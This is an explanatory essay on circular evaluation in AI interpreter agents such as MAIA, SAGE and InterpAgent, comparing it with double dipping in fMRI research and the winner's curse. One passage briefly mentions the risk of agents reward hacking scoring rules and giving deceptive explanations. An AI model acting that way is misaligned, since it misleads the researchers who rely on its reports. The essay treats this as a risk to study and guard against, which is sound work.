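# Circular evaluation when AI agents design their own interpretability experiments

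## How an interpreter agent works and where its evidence comes from

An interpreter agent is an AI system that designs and runs experiments on another neural network to explain part of it. It proposes a hypothesis about what the part responds to, writes inputs that test the hypothesis, records the responses and revises the hypothesis. Researchers began to build such agents in 2023, mainly because large networks have far more parts than people could examine by hand. But an agent that chooses its own experiments also chooses the evidence for its conclusions, which makes its work hard to grade. If an explanation is graded on the same data the agent used to form it, the evaluation is circular and the grade tends to be too high.

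### Units, activations and explanations

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of simple calculations. The network that an agent studies is called its subject model, and the part it tries to explain is called a unit. The most basic unit is the neuron, which computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron has one activation for each token. If its activation is high on the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else, the neuron probably has something to do with blue. Attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, can also be units.

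Most neurons are less tidy than that. They are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things with no connection a person can see. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount, this drove researchers to look for better units, and the sparse autoencoder became a standard way to get them. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the subject model's activations from a few active parts. Its encoder turns a vector of activations x into a much longer vector f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂. In the basic version, training minimises

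‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in f, and the weight λ sets how hard training pushes them towards zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one sparse-autoencoder feature, which corresponds to a direction in the subject model's activations. One autoencoder in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) had 131,000 features, and fewer than 60 were active at any one time. The features come without labels, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

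An explanation is a label that describes in words what makes a unit respond or what the unit does, for example "Python code that reads or writes files".

### The one-shot method

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, from 2023, set the pattern for writing these labels automatically. The researchers run the subject model over a large body of text and collect the passages on which a unit activates most. They show these passages to a language model, the explainer, and ask it what activates the unit. A scorer, which is a model or rule, then predicts the unit's responses from the explanation alone and grades the explanation by how accurate those predictions are.

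GPT-4 did both jobs for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to *Automated Interpretability*, class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), it saw the top 20 of 50,000 inputs for each neuron. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got an explanation that scored 0.8 or better, where 1 would be a perfect match. Paulo and colleagues later showed an open-weight model 40 short passages per feature and put the cost at $200 for a million features.

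Three types of scorer are especially common in this field. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the unit activates on each token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out the ones that activate the unit. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit.

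An explainer that is asked only once never gets to check its guess. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether each neuron fired on all the inputs described in GPT-4's explanation and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a feature in the language model Qwen3-4B whose existing one-shot label was English negative contractions with "n't". The SAGE agent wrote sentences with "won't" and "don't", saw no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". The top passages would not reliably have shown this error, because passages with "won't" and "don't" don't activate the feature and so would not be among them.

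### The agent loop in MAIA

OpenAI's researchers had already said they would like models to form, test and iterate on hypotheses as a human researcher does. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early attempt, MAIA, which was built for networks that process images. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time. It wrote short Python programs that called a set of tools, and the surrounding software ran the programs and returned the results.

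One tool searches ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and returns the 15 images that activate the unit most, with the responsible regions highlighted. Another generates new images from text prompts that MAIA writes. A third is meant to change one thing in an image and leave the rest unchanged. MAIA can also send images to a new instance of GPT-4V, which has no access to the earlier experiments, and request a description of each image or a summary of what they have in common. A logging tool stores results for later rounds.

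A run on one neuron usually starts with the 15 photographs. MAIA summarises what they have in common and lists hypotheses, some general and some specific, including combinations such as "dogs OR cars OR birds". It then writes an experiment. An example in the tool documentation generates a picture of a dog standing on grass, replaces the dog with a lion, and compares the neuron's activations for the two pictures. MAIA uses the results to update its list and writes the next experiment. When it is confident, it stops and gives a short label and a longer description.

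The evidence in a MAIA run comes from real photographs, chosen by how strongly they activate the unit, and synthetic images that MAIA requests to test a hypothesis. Neither source is close to a random sample of what the network encounters, but both are useful. When Rott Shaham and colleagues removed either the photograph search or the image generator, average performance fell below that of the full system.

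Two details of the set-up affect which results can change MAIA's hypotheses. First, the instructions include the line "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." Read literally, this line lets MAIA revise its hypotheses after an unexpected success but not after an unexpected failure. The instructions also tell MAIA to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis, so it is hard to say how much this line mattered in practice. Second, MAIA chooses what to record in its log, and any result it leaves out is unavailable in later rounds.

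Rott Shaham and colleagues warned that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. They had added the fresh copy of GPT-4V partly to limit confirmation bias. In an example from their appendix, MAIA generated a single underwater image that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the photographs had. It then returned a label specific to that image without trying anything else, so the image that suggested the label was also the only evidence for it.

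### Agents since MAIA

Newer agents keep the loop and apply it to more kinds of unit, mostly in language models. SAGE tests several hypotheses about a sparse-autoencoder feature in parallel, using GPT-5 as explainer, test designer, analyst and reviewer. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) adds a second agent that finds features worth explaining. The agent in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output, over up to ten rounds of revision. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the task by giving an agent a concept and having it find the best feature for that concept among more than 131,000.

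Two groups work on circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a task together. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent that observes a component, forms a hypothesis and then intervenes on the component to test it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave a similar job to Claude Opus 4.1, which made about 14 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. They also gave a one-shot system a fixed set of experimental results for the same components. The two systems did about equally well when measured against published human explanations. This suggests that running more experiments may not produce better explanations, but only if the published explanations are a fair standard, which Haklay and colleagues doubt.

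### What makes an evaluation circular

Suppose an agent looks at the passages that activate a unit most strongly and decides that the unit detects dogs. It writes twelve sentences about dogs. The unit fires on all twelve, so the agent reports success, even though the unit fires on sentences about any animal.

Each of the twelve sentences was a positive test, an input that the current explanation says should activate the unit. We would expect all twelve to activate it whether it detects dogs or animals in general. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is therefore 1, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either, and neither would another hundred dog sentences. Adding twelve sentences about tax law as controls would not help much, because both hypotheses predict that the unit stays inactive on them, and both would then fit all 24 results.

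Text sampled independently of the agent's explanation would give a different score. Suppose one in five of the passages that activate the unit mentions a dog, and the passages that don't activate it contain no animals. The explanation "dogs" then correctly classifies 20% of the activating passages and 100% of the others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5. The same explanation scored 1.0 on the agent's own test. The lion edit from MAIA's documentation would have exposed the mistake, so agents can run the right experiment, but a test designed around the explanation doesn't require them to.

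Scientists call the general error circular analysis, or double dipping: using the same data to select something and to measure it, when the measurement is not independent of the selection. It helps to split all the data in a project accordingly. Selection data are whatever influenced the choice of unit, explanation or test. Confirmation data influenced none of those choices, and they serve only for the final test. An evaluation becomes circular when selection data, or data derived from them, do the work of confirmation data. With an interpreter agent this can happen by four routes:

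1. Selection on reused data. An agent tries five explanations, keeps the one with the highest score, and reports that score. Some of the winner's lead was luck with those particular passages, and the reported number includes the luck. The same goes for a unit that someone picked out because it separated two groups of texts, if those texts then serve as the proof that it separates them.
2. Tests written from the explanation. This is the dog case, and it is close to real practice. SAGE accepts an explanation when text written to fit it activates the feature strongly. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent writes twelve predicted positives for each hypothesis, along with twelve matched controls, and how much the controls help depends on whether they land where rival explanations disagree.
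3. Test items that reveal the answer. Imagine a detection test in which every activating passage is computer code and every other passage is a recipe. A scorer could sort them into the right two groups with hardly any help from the explanation, and the explanation would get the credit. A useful baseline here is an explanation-free rule, one that never reads the explanation at all.
4. Knowledge the agent already had. If the reference answer comes from a published paper and the agent's language model saw that paper in training, a match between the two says little about the experiments in between.

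An agent may recall published findings instead of discovering them through its experiments. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six published circuit analyses, and it looked competitive with the human experts. They then found evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the findings for at least one of the tasks, and that it could guess others from superficial cues. Khan and colleagues left one famous circuit out of their benchmark for this reason. That circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers have written about it so often that an agent could recite the answer without running any experiments.

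### Circularity, ordinary error and cheating

Many errors in these systems don't involve circularity. MAIA's image editor had trouble with unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase, and the faulty pictures sometimes led MAIA to a wrong conclusion. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, only 52% of code runs finished without an error when the agent used GPT-5.4, against 93% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such errors can lower a grade as easily as raise it, and better tools reduce them. Better tools don't fix circularity, which biases results towards success, because even a perfect image generator would still have drawn twelve dogs.

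Deliberate cheating is a separate problem. Barez and colleagues list reward hacking (exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task) and deceptive explanations among the risks that grow as people step back from the process. These risks are serious and call for monitoring what the agent does and why. But the agent in the dog example followed a reasonable-looking procedure, recorded its results accurately and believed its conclusion, in whatever sense an AI system believes things. An auditor checking the full log for dishonesty would find none, even though the explanation was wrong.

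## Double dipping in neuroscience: the documented cases and the remedies

Honest, careful researchers made the same kind of mistake in brain imaging years before anyone built an interpreter agent, and neuroscientists have since measured how badly it can distort results. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers group voxels into a region of interest to analyse them together, choosing them either by anatomy or by how they responded during a scan.

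Every measurement contains some noise, so choosing the voxels that respond most to faces in a scan will select some that really do respond to faces and some whose readings were high only by chance. If the researchers then report the average response of those voxels in the same scan, it will be too high.

The blogger Neuroskeptic recounts an early case in *Voodoo Neuroscience Revisited* (2012). In 2006, Grill-Spector and colleagues reported that single voxels in face-selective brain regions had a variety of stable image preferences. Baker and colleagues ran the same analysis on voxels from the nasal cavity and found a similar variety. Grill-Spector's team quickly conceded that some of its conclusions were wrong.

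### How common the error was

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) examined all 134 fMRI papers that *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 papers gave too little detail to judge, so the true share was between 42% and 57%.

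A paper counted towards that figure if it contained a single such analysis, even one that its main claim did not depend on, so the figure does not measure how many papers reached false conclusions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had no way to tell how large each distortion was, and many may have been small. But the distortions tend to favour the hypothesis that guided the selection. Circular results look cleaner and stronger, which makes them easier to publish, so a field can drift towards circular methods without anybody intending it.

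### Decoding a task from random numbers

To show how large the distortion can get, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used real brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task people judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers tested whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, could reveal which task a person was doing and what category of object they saw.

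The analysis followed common practice. The researchers pooled all the scanning runs and kept every voxel that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then used the odd-numbered runs for training and the even-numbered runs for testing. For each pair of conditions, they assigned a test pattern to whichever condition had the more similar training pattern. These assignments were correct more than 90% of the time for both the task and the category, compared with 50% for guessing.

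Then they ran the same analysis on numbers from a random generator and got equivalent results.

Splitting the data into training and test runs did not make the test independent, because the voxels had already been chosen using both halves. A voxel of pure noise was chosen if it happened to respond more strongly to the same condition in the odd runs and the even runs. The chosen voxels therefore agreed across the split even when they contained only noise.

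When the researchers chose voxels without looking at the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75%, which was still significant and matched an earlier study. So the task finding was an artefact and the category finding was real but overstated, and a reader could not have known this from the original results. Similarly, holding back test passages when evaluating a language model does little good if somebody has already used them to choose the unit.

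### A false difference in a real region

The lax threshold could explain that result, since p < 0.001 is not strict when there are thousands of voxels to test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues' second experiment avoided this problem by properly correcting for the number of tests. They simulated a brain volume of 30 × 30 × 20 voxels, with a block of 100 voxels in the middle that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They added noise, smoothed the data, and searched for voxels that were more active in A than in D. The search found the right region.

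They then used the same data to compare A with B inside that region. The true difference was zero, so a valid test at p < 0.05 should give a false positive in about 5 of every 100 simulations. This comparison gave 20. At p < 0.01, where a valid test should give about 1, it gave 9.

The false effect came from voxels near the edge of the region. These voxels were more likely to be included if noise had raised their A measurements, but noise in their B measurements made no difference because the search didn't use them. The region as a whole therefore looked more active in A than in B. A strict threshold guards against finding a region where none exists, but it can still leave the outline slightly wrong, which was enough to bias the comparison.

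This distortion was much milder than the one in the decoding experiment. Kriegeskorte and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom the selection has to fit noise. Selecting a scattered set of voxels allows much more freedom than selecting a single connected blob. A classifier that gives each of 100 voxels its own weight has even more, and can perfectly separate 100 brain patterns into two groups even if the patterns are random. An agent that picks from thousands of units and words its explanation freely is probably nearer the flexible end of this range.

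### When selection does no harm

Selecting data is often necessary and isn't always circular. Kriegeskorte and colleagues consider selection harmless only if the result statistic is independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis that the effect does not exist. Suppose researchers choose the amygdala from an anatomical atlas and then test whether it responds to fearful faces. The test is safe because using the atlas could not create the appearance of a response if there were none. If they instead choose voxels that responded to fearful faces in the same data, the test result is no longer independent of the selection.

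A popular shortcut is to select voxels using one comparison and test them on another that looks unrelated. For example, researchers might select voxels with a high total response to conditions A and B, then test the difference between A and B. In fMRI analysis, these comparisons are called contrasts, and their weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The weights are orthogonal because their entry-by-entry products sum to zero. Many researchers took this to mean that the selection could not affect the test.

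Whether it can also depends on the design of the experiment. For a standard least-squares analysis with independent noise, the condition is

c_selᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ c_test = 0

where c_sel and c_test hold the weights of the two contrasts and the matrix X records which condition was running at each time point. In the simplest case, with n_A measurements of condition A and n_B of condition B, the left side works out as 1/n_A − 1/n_B. That is zero only if the two numbers are equal.

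Suppose there are 150 measurements of A and 50 of B. The average for B is then noisier, so if a voxel has a very high sum of the two averages by chance, noise in B is the more likely cause. Selecting voxels by this sum therefore favors those with inflated B responses, which makes the difference A − B too low. More realistically, an experiment might show faces for as long as places and objects combined. Selecting voxels that respond to pictures in general would then bias any comparison of faces with the rest.

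Noise that carries over from one moment to the next, as it does in fMRI, can also break the independence. If a matrix S describes the carry-over, the full condition becomes

c_selᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ S Sᵀ X (XᵀX)⁻¹ c_test = 0

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked this by generating 200,000 series of pure noise and selecting the 1% with the highest A + B. In the selected series, A − B was unbiased when the design was balanced and the noise was independent, but biased when the numbers of measurements were unequal or carry-over was strong. They conclude that researchers who select data bear the burden of showing that the selection cannot bias the result, because failing to think of a way it might is weak evidence that it does not.

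### A policy for avoiding circularity

The paper and its long supplement turn this into a procedure:

1. Decide whether you need to select at all. Researchers can often test every voxel in the brain, correct for the number of tests, and report the whole map.
2. If you do need to select, try to demonstrate that the results are independent of the selection. If you can, use all the data for both, since this gives the most statistical power.
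3. If you can't, split the data. Use one part to select and the other to measure.
4. If you can't split the data either, simulate how the selection affects the results and correct for it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no study that had done this in 2009. As a last resort, publish the biased numbers with a visible mark on each one.

The third step is to separate selection data from confirmation data. Researchers can then explore the selection data freely and fit models of any complexity, provided they don't resume exploring or fitting after seeing the confirmation data.

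The two parts of the data can come from the same people, as long as their noise is independent. If researchers assign alternate brain images to the two parts, the noise will not be independent, because images taken a couple of seconds apart share noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend splitting by whole scanning runs, with odd runs in one part and even runs in the other.

Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently. Researchers divide the data into several parts, select on all but one, measure the effect in the part left out, and repeat until they have measured it in every part. They have to redo the selection each time, because selecting once on all the data and cross-validating only the later steps repeats the mistake from the decoding experiment.

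In the supplement, Kriegeskorte and colleagues also respond to objections. One is that splitting the data leaves too little to detect anything. They reply that a study has to use some data for selection to have a specific hypothesis to test, and that a study with too little power for a correct analysis needs more data. Another objection is that a circular analysis might be acceptable as a mere description. They reject this too, because selection distorts the description itself, so the bar in the chart is the wrong height even if no one runs a significance test on it.

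The policy assumes that researchers have a fixed dataset to divide. An interpreter agent keeps generating new data in response to what it finds, as neuroscientists do when they design stimuli in a closed loop. This makes the third step harder to apply.

### Correlations that were too high

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) started from published correlations that seemed impossibly high. In one study, 13 people played a game in which the other players excluded them. Their reported distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. In another study, proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with one brain area's response to angry speech.

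Measurement error limits how high such correlations should go:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when researchers repeat it. Vul and colleagues put it at about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if a brain area completely determined a trait (r_true = 1), we would expect an observed correlation of only about 0.74, but many published correlations were higher.

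To find out why, they collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Researchers replied for 53 of the articles. In 28 of those, the researchers had correlated the trait with every voxel separately, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation for those voxels in the same data.

Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure with 10 imaginary subjects, 10,000 voxels and no real relationship between brain and trait. With so few subjects, a voxel needs a correlation of roughly 0.7 or more to pass a threshold of p < 0.01. Dozens of the 10,000 pass by chance, and their average activity correlates very highly with the trait. The scatterplot also looks tidy, so the usual check for outliers doesn't reveal the problem.

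They repeated the demonstration with share prices, choosing from 3,315 stocks those that had correlated most strongly with the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, over 10 trading days. The average correlation was −0.87. It is no basis for investing, because there is no reason to expect those stocks to follow the weather next month.

Selection can also create an apparent difference between groups. One study reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03), while activity in another region correlated with jealousy in women (0.88) but not in men (−0.07). The researchers had chosen the insula voxel for its correlation in men and the other voxel for its correlation in women. Each high correlation therefore came from the group used to select the voxel, and random data could have produced the same pattern.

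Vul and colleagues recommend that researchers either choose the region without looking at the trait scores, or choose it using half of the scanning runs and measure the correlation on the other half.

### What the criticised authors replied

The paper had first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and the replies were heated. The main defence was that nobody had relied on the size of the correlations. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager argue that the studies made a single inference when they searched the whole brain for voxels that correlated reliably with a trait. On this view, the correlation and scatterplot printed afterwards only described what the search had found. Lindquist and Gelman's *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging* summarises a similar reply by Jabbi and colleagues, who wrote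 that whether and where a correlation exists often matters more than how strong it is. Nichols and Poline's *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009) called the original argument overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound methods.

This defence is partly right. If researchers correct properly for the number of tests, a whole-brain search can show that a correlation is not zero, and choosing the best voxels afterwards doesn't undo that. But Lindquist and Gelman point out that the correction doesn't fix the estimated size of the correlation, which remains badly inflated. They also doubt that showing a correlation is not zero is very informative, because so many things affect blood flow in the brain that, with enough subjects, one would expect significant correlations almost everywhere.

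Some researchers had treated the sizes of the correlations as more than description. *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), by Vul, Harris and colleagues, cites a 2005 article that Lieberman co-authored. The article compared a brain measure that accounted for 74% of the variation in people's scores with a questionnaire that accounted for 16%, and concluded that the brain measure was a substantially better predictor. Only the 74% figure came from a circular analysis.

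Lieberman and colleagues also found that Vul and colleagues' draft had left out 54 correlations. Vul and colleagues added all but 35, which came from one paper whose relevance they disputed. Even with those 35 included, 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 came from circular analyses. Lieberman and colleagues also noted that the average study had 18 subjects, and that pure noise would seldom produce a correlation of 0.8 in a group that size. Vul and colleagues answered that the studies reporting correlations of 0.8 or more had 12 subjects on average. Yarkoni, another commentator, thought small samples were the main cause of the inflated correlations. Vul and colleagues agreed that small samples make the problem worse, because correlations vary more by chance in small groups and selecting the highest ones then inflates the results more.

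At the time, Vul and colleagues knew of one reanalysis that measured how much a correlation had been inflated. In it, Poldrack and Mumford found that a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 with independent data, which reduced the variation explained from 66% to 31%. We can't infer the typical inflation from one case, because it depends on the number of voxels, the threshold, the noise and the size of the true effect.

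The defence that only the existence of an effect matters would be of little use to an interpreter agent, because an explanation's score measures the effect's size. If an explanation has a reported accuracy of 0.9, people want to know whether that figure is right, since few doubt that the explanation is related to its unit.

Lindquist and Gelman suggest using a multilevel model, which doesn't require splitting the data. The model treats each voxel's measured correlation as a noisy measurement of its true correlation, and assumes that the true correlations come from a common distribution, which it also estimates. It pulls every estimate towards the overall average, and pulls the noisiest ones most, so a voxel that stands out by luck ends up much closer to the average. Lindquist and Gelman acknowledge that this is difficult in practice, partly because neighbouring voxels are not independent.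 Lazar (2009), in her *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, observes that the underlying problem is ordinary selection bias, which is not new or unique to brain scans.

### Whether practice improved

Ten years later, Button (2019) asked in *Double dipping revisited* whether double dipping was a thing of the past. She answered no or, more optimistically, "not yet". She did not repeat the count of papers from 2008, so her answer rests on indirect signs.

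Researchers began to share data on a large scale, and one service held scans from more than 50,000 people. This lets a team use other people's scans to choose which brain region to analyse, and keep all of its own scans for the test. In 2009, a widely publicised scan showed apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. After that year, it was hard for anyone in the field to be unaware of the statistical problems.

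But the average fMRI study in 2015 still had only 19 participants, too few to divide comfortably into two groups. Splitting each person's runs, as Vul and colleagues had proposed, avoids this problem by keeping everyone in both halves. However, this split shows only that a result holds for those people, and Vul and colleagues later accepted that a test on different people might be necessary.

Button also argues that independent data are not enough. Researchers could try several nominally independent ways of choosing a region and report the one that gave the best result. To rule this out, they have to show that they chose the method beforehand, usually by preregistering, which means filing a dated plan before collecting data. Few fMRI researchers did this. Button found 102 registrations related to fMRI on the main public registry since 2013, against 26,068 fMRI articles in the same period.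 For eye-tracking research the figures were 328 and 5,029, a rate more than 16 times as high.

*Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, a more recent preregistered replication, shows a full version of the remedy. Researchers searched half of their brain scans for areas whose volume correlated with people's political views. They found a negative correlation between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex, and registered it as a prediction before analysing the other half. The prediction failed in that second half. Without this test, the correlation could easily have entered the literature as a finding.

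### Known facts presented as discoveries

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a form of circularity that survives replication. Researchers propose a new feature of the brain and test it against a null model, a simplified account of what the data would look like without that feature. If the null model leaves out well-known facts that already imply the feature, the researchers will almost always reject it. They then announce a discovery, although they have only redescribed a known fact. Rubinov calls this a circular analysis of knowledge, to distinguish it from the circular analysis of noise that Kriegeskorte and colleagues studied. New data can expose a result that came from noise, because noise doesn't repeat, but a known fact will be true of the new data as well.

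His examples come from network neuroscience, which treats the brain as a set of connected points. Many studies have reported that the cortex has a "small-world" structure, with tight local clusters and shortcuts between distant parts. But researchers already knew that the cortex is made of connected modules, and a network of connected modules is automatically a small world. So we learn nothing new by testing for small-world structure against a network without modules.

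The proper comparison is with a benchmark model, which keeps everything important that is already known and randomises the rest. Rubinov demonstrates this on a toy network with a supposedly special core, which scored 3.02 on his measure. Randomised networks without the known modules had a median score of 2.72, so the core looked significant (p < 0.01). When the randomised networks kept the modules, their median rose to 3.00 and the core no longer stood out (p = 0.36). An interpreter agent's explanation can likewise beat random guessing on fresh passages and still do no better than a rule that uses no explanation.

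Rubinov evaluated network-neuroscience studies from ten journals over five years and judged that 56% contained at least one circular analysis of knowledge. Extrapolating to the whole field, he estimated that the problem affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. He says this rough estimate could be too high or too low, depending on how well his sample represents the field. The estimate also depends on which facts one counts as already known, which is harder to settle than whether two analyses used the same scans. Like Kriegeskorte and colleagues, he did not try to determine how many of the studies' main conclusions would have to change.

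## Choosing units and explanations on the data that then grade them

Neural networks lack one source of error that misled brain researchers. A brain responds slightly differently each time a person sees the same face, and double dipping selects the responses that look favorable by chance. A network with fixed weights gives the same activations every time it processes the same sentence, apart from tiny rounding differences. The highest-scoring explanation can therefore seem to be the best one, though repeatable measurements don't guarantee that it is.

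An explanation's score should measure how well it predicts a unit's responses to text in general, but an agent has to estimate this from a few inputs. Suppose the explanation "dogs" correctly predicts the unit's response to 70% of all the texts we care about. It might get 20 right in one set of 24 texts and 14 in another, depending on which texts the agent happens to draw. If a language model writes the texts, it will write different ones next time, some easier than others. If a language model also judges which texts fit the explanation, its decisions on borderline cases can change between runs.

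Determinism makes this noise easier to miss. When neuroscientists scan the same people again, an inflated effect often shrinks, but rerunning a network on the same 24 sentences gives the same activations, which looks like a successful replication.

The objection holds if the agent can test every input that matters. A network that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 99 has only 10,000 possible inputs. An explanation's accuracy on all 10,000 is its true accuracy, so picking the explanation with the highest accuracy does no harm. Nobody can test every input for a unit that responds to English sentences.

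### How far luck raises the winning score

Suppose an agent compares K explanations that are all equally good, with a true score of q. Each measured score equals q plus an error, and the errors have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the test. The errors may be correlated, because one odd sentence can trip up several explanations at once. If r is the correlation between any two of them, we can write the error of explanation k as

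e_k = s × (√r × Z₀ + √(1 − r) × Z_k)

where Z₀ and all the Z_k are independent standard normal variables. The Z₀ part raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no effect on which explanation wins, and it averages out to zero. The Z_k part decides the winner. The winner's expected score is therefore

q + s × √(1 − r) × E[max of K standard normals]

The last factor is 0.56 for two explanations, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

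If five explanations each have a true balanced accuracy of 0.70, and we test them on 12 inputs that activate the unit and 12 that don't, the standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 24), or about 0.094. This assumes they are equally accurate on both kinds of input. If their errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will on average be 0.70 + 0.094 × 1.163, or about 0.81, where 1.163 is the expected maximum of five independent standard normal variables. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the highest score will average about 0.78. In both cases the top-scoring explanation is no better than the other four, and we would expect it to score 0.70 on new inputs.

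Larger tests reduce the problem slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of inputs. With 100 inputs of each kind and independent errors, the winner would still score about 0.74. The problem is worst when all the explanations are equally good. If one is much better than the rest, it will win regardless of luck, and its score will be close to its true value.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) simulated its effect on a standard 90% confidence interval. The interval around the winner's score contained the true value in fewer than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets when the candidates did not really differ, and in 89% when there was a strong real difference.

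In another of their simulations, one candidate really was the best. The standard interval contained the true value 94% of the time when that candidate won, and never when another one did. Widening the intervals to account for the number of candidates raised the second rate from 0% to 81%, still short of 90%. So a winning score is most misleading when the wrong candidate has won.

The candidates in those simulations had one measurement each, so no data could be held back for a second test. Explanations are easier to deal with because an agent can score the winning explanation on new inputs, which serve as confirmation data.

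### InterpAgent's win rates

InterpAgent, the system that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando published in May 2026, starts with a one-shot explanation of each feature as the baseline. The language model that wrote the baseline then produces up to four refined explanations. To choose among them, the system ranks the baseline and the refinements on seven metrics and averages the ranks. The metrics include detection and fuzzing scores, a language model's rating of how well the explanation fits the evidence, and two measures of how far the feature's activations differ between positive and negative examples. These two measures are the p-value of a t-test and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

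A refined explanation ranked first for 79.2% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the explainer, 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 63.5% with GPT-4o mini. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently outperforms the one-shot baseline.

But the baseline competes against four refined explanations. If all five were interchangeable, each would score highest on a fifth of the features, so a refined explanation would score highest 80% of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly 80%, Claude's is slightly above it, and GPT-4o mini's is well below it.

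The table gives the percentage of features for which each candidate ranked first. The last two columns add a new calculation, based on the paper's published percentages, that tests whether all five candidates were equally likely to rank first.

| Explainer and layer | Features | Baseline | Refined 1 | Refined 2 | Refined 3 | Refined 4 | Chi-square | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 0.51 |
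| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 | about 380 | < 0.001 |

In the first row, the five candidates won 41, 49, 35, 35 and 40 times, where equal chances would give an average of 40 each. Squaring the differences, dividing each by 40 and adding them up gives 3.3. With four degrees of freedom, chance alone produces a value above 9.5 about 5% of the time, so 3.3 is unremarkable. The results for Gemini and Claude are consistent with the system picking the winner at random.

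This doesn't show that refinement failed. A test on 60 or 200 features can easily miss a modest difference. The 80% figure also assumes that the refined explanations resemble each other no more than they resemble the baseline. If the four were nearly identical, they would score about the same, and if they were only as good as the baseline, the best of them would beat it only about half the time. A win rate of 79% would then be good evidence of improvement. The loop can also stop early, which leaves fewer than five candidates and lowers the chance rate below 80%.

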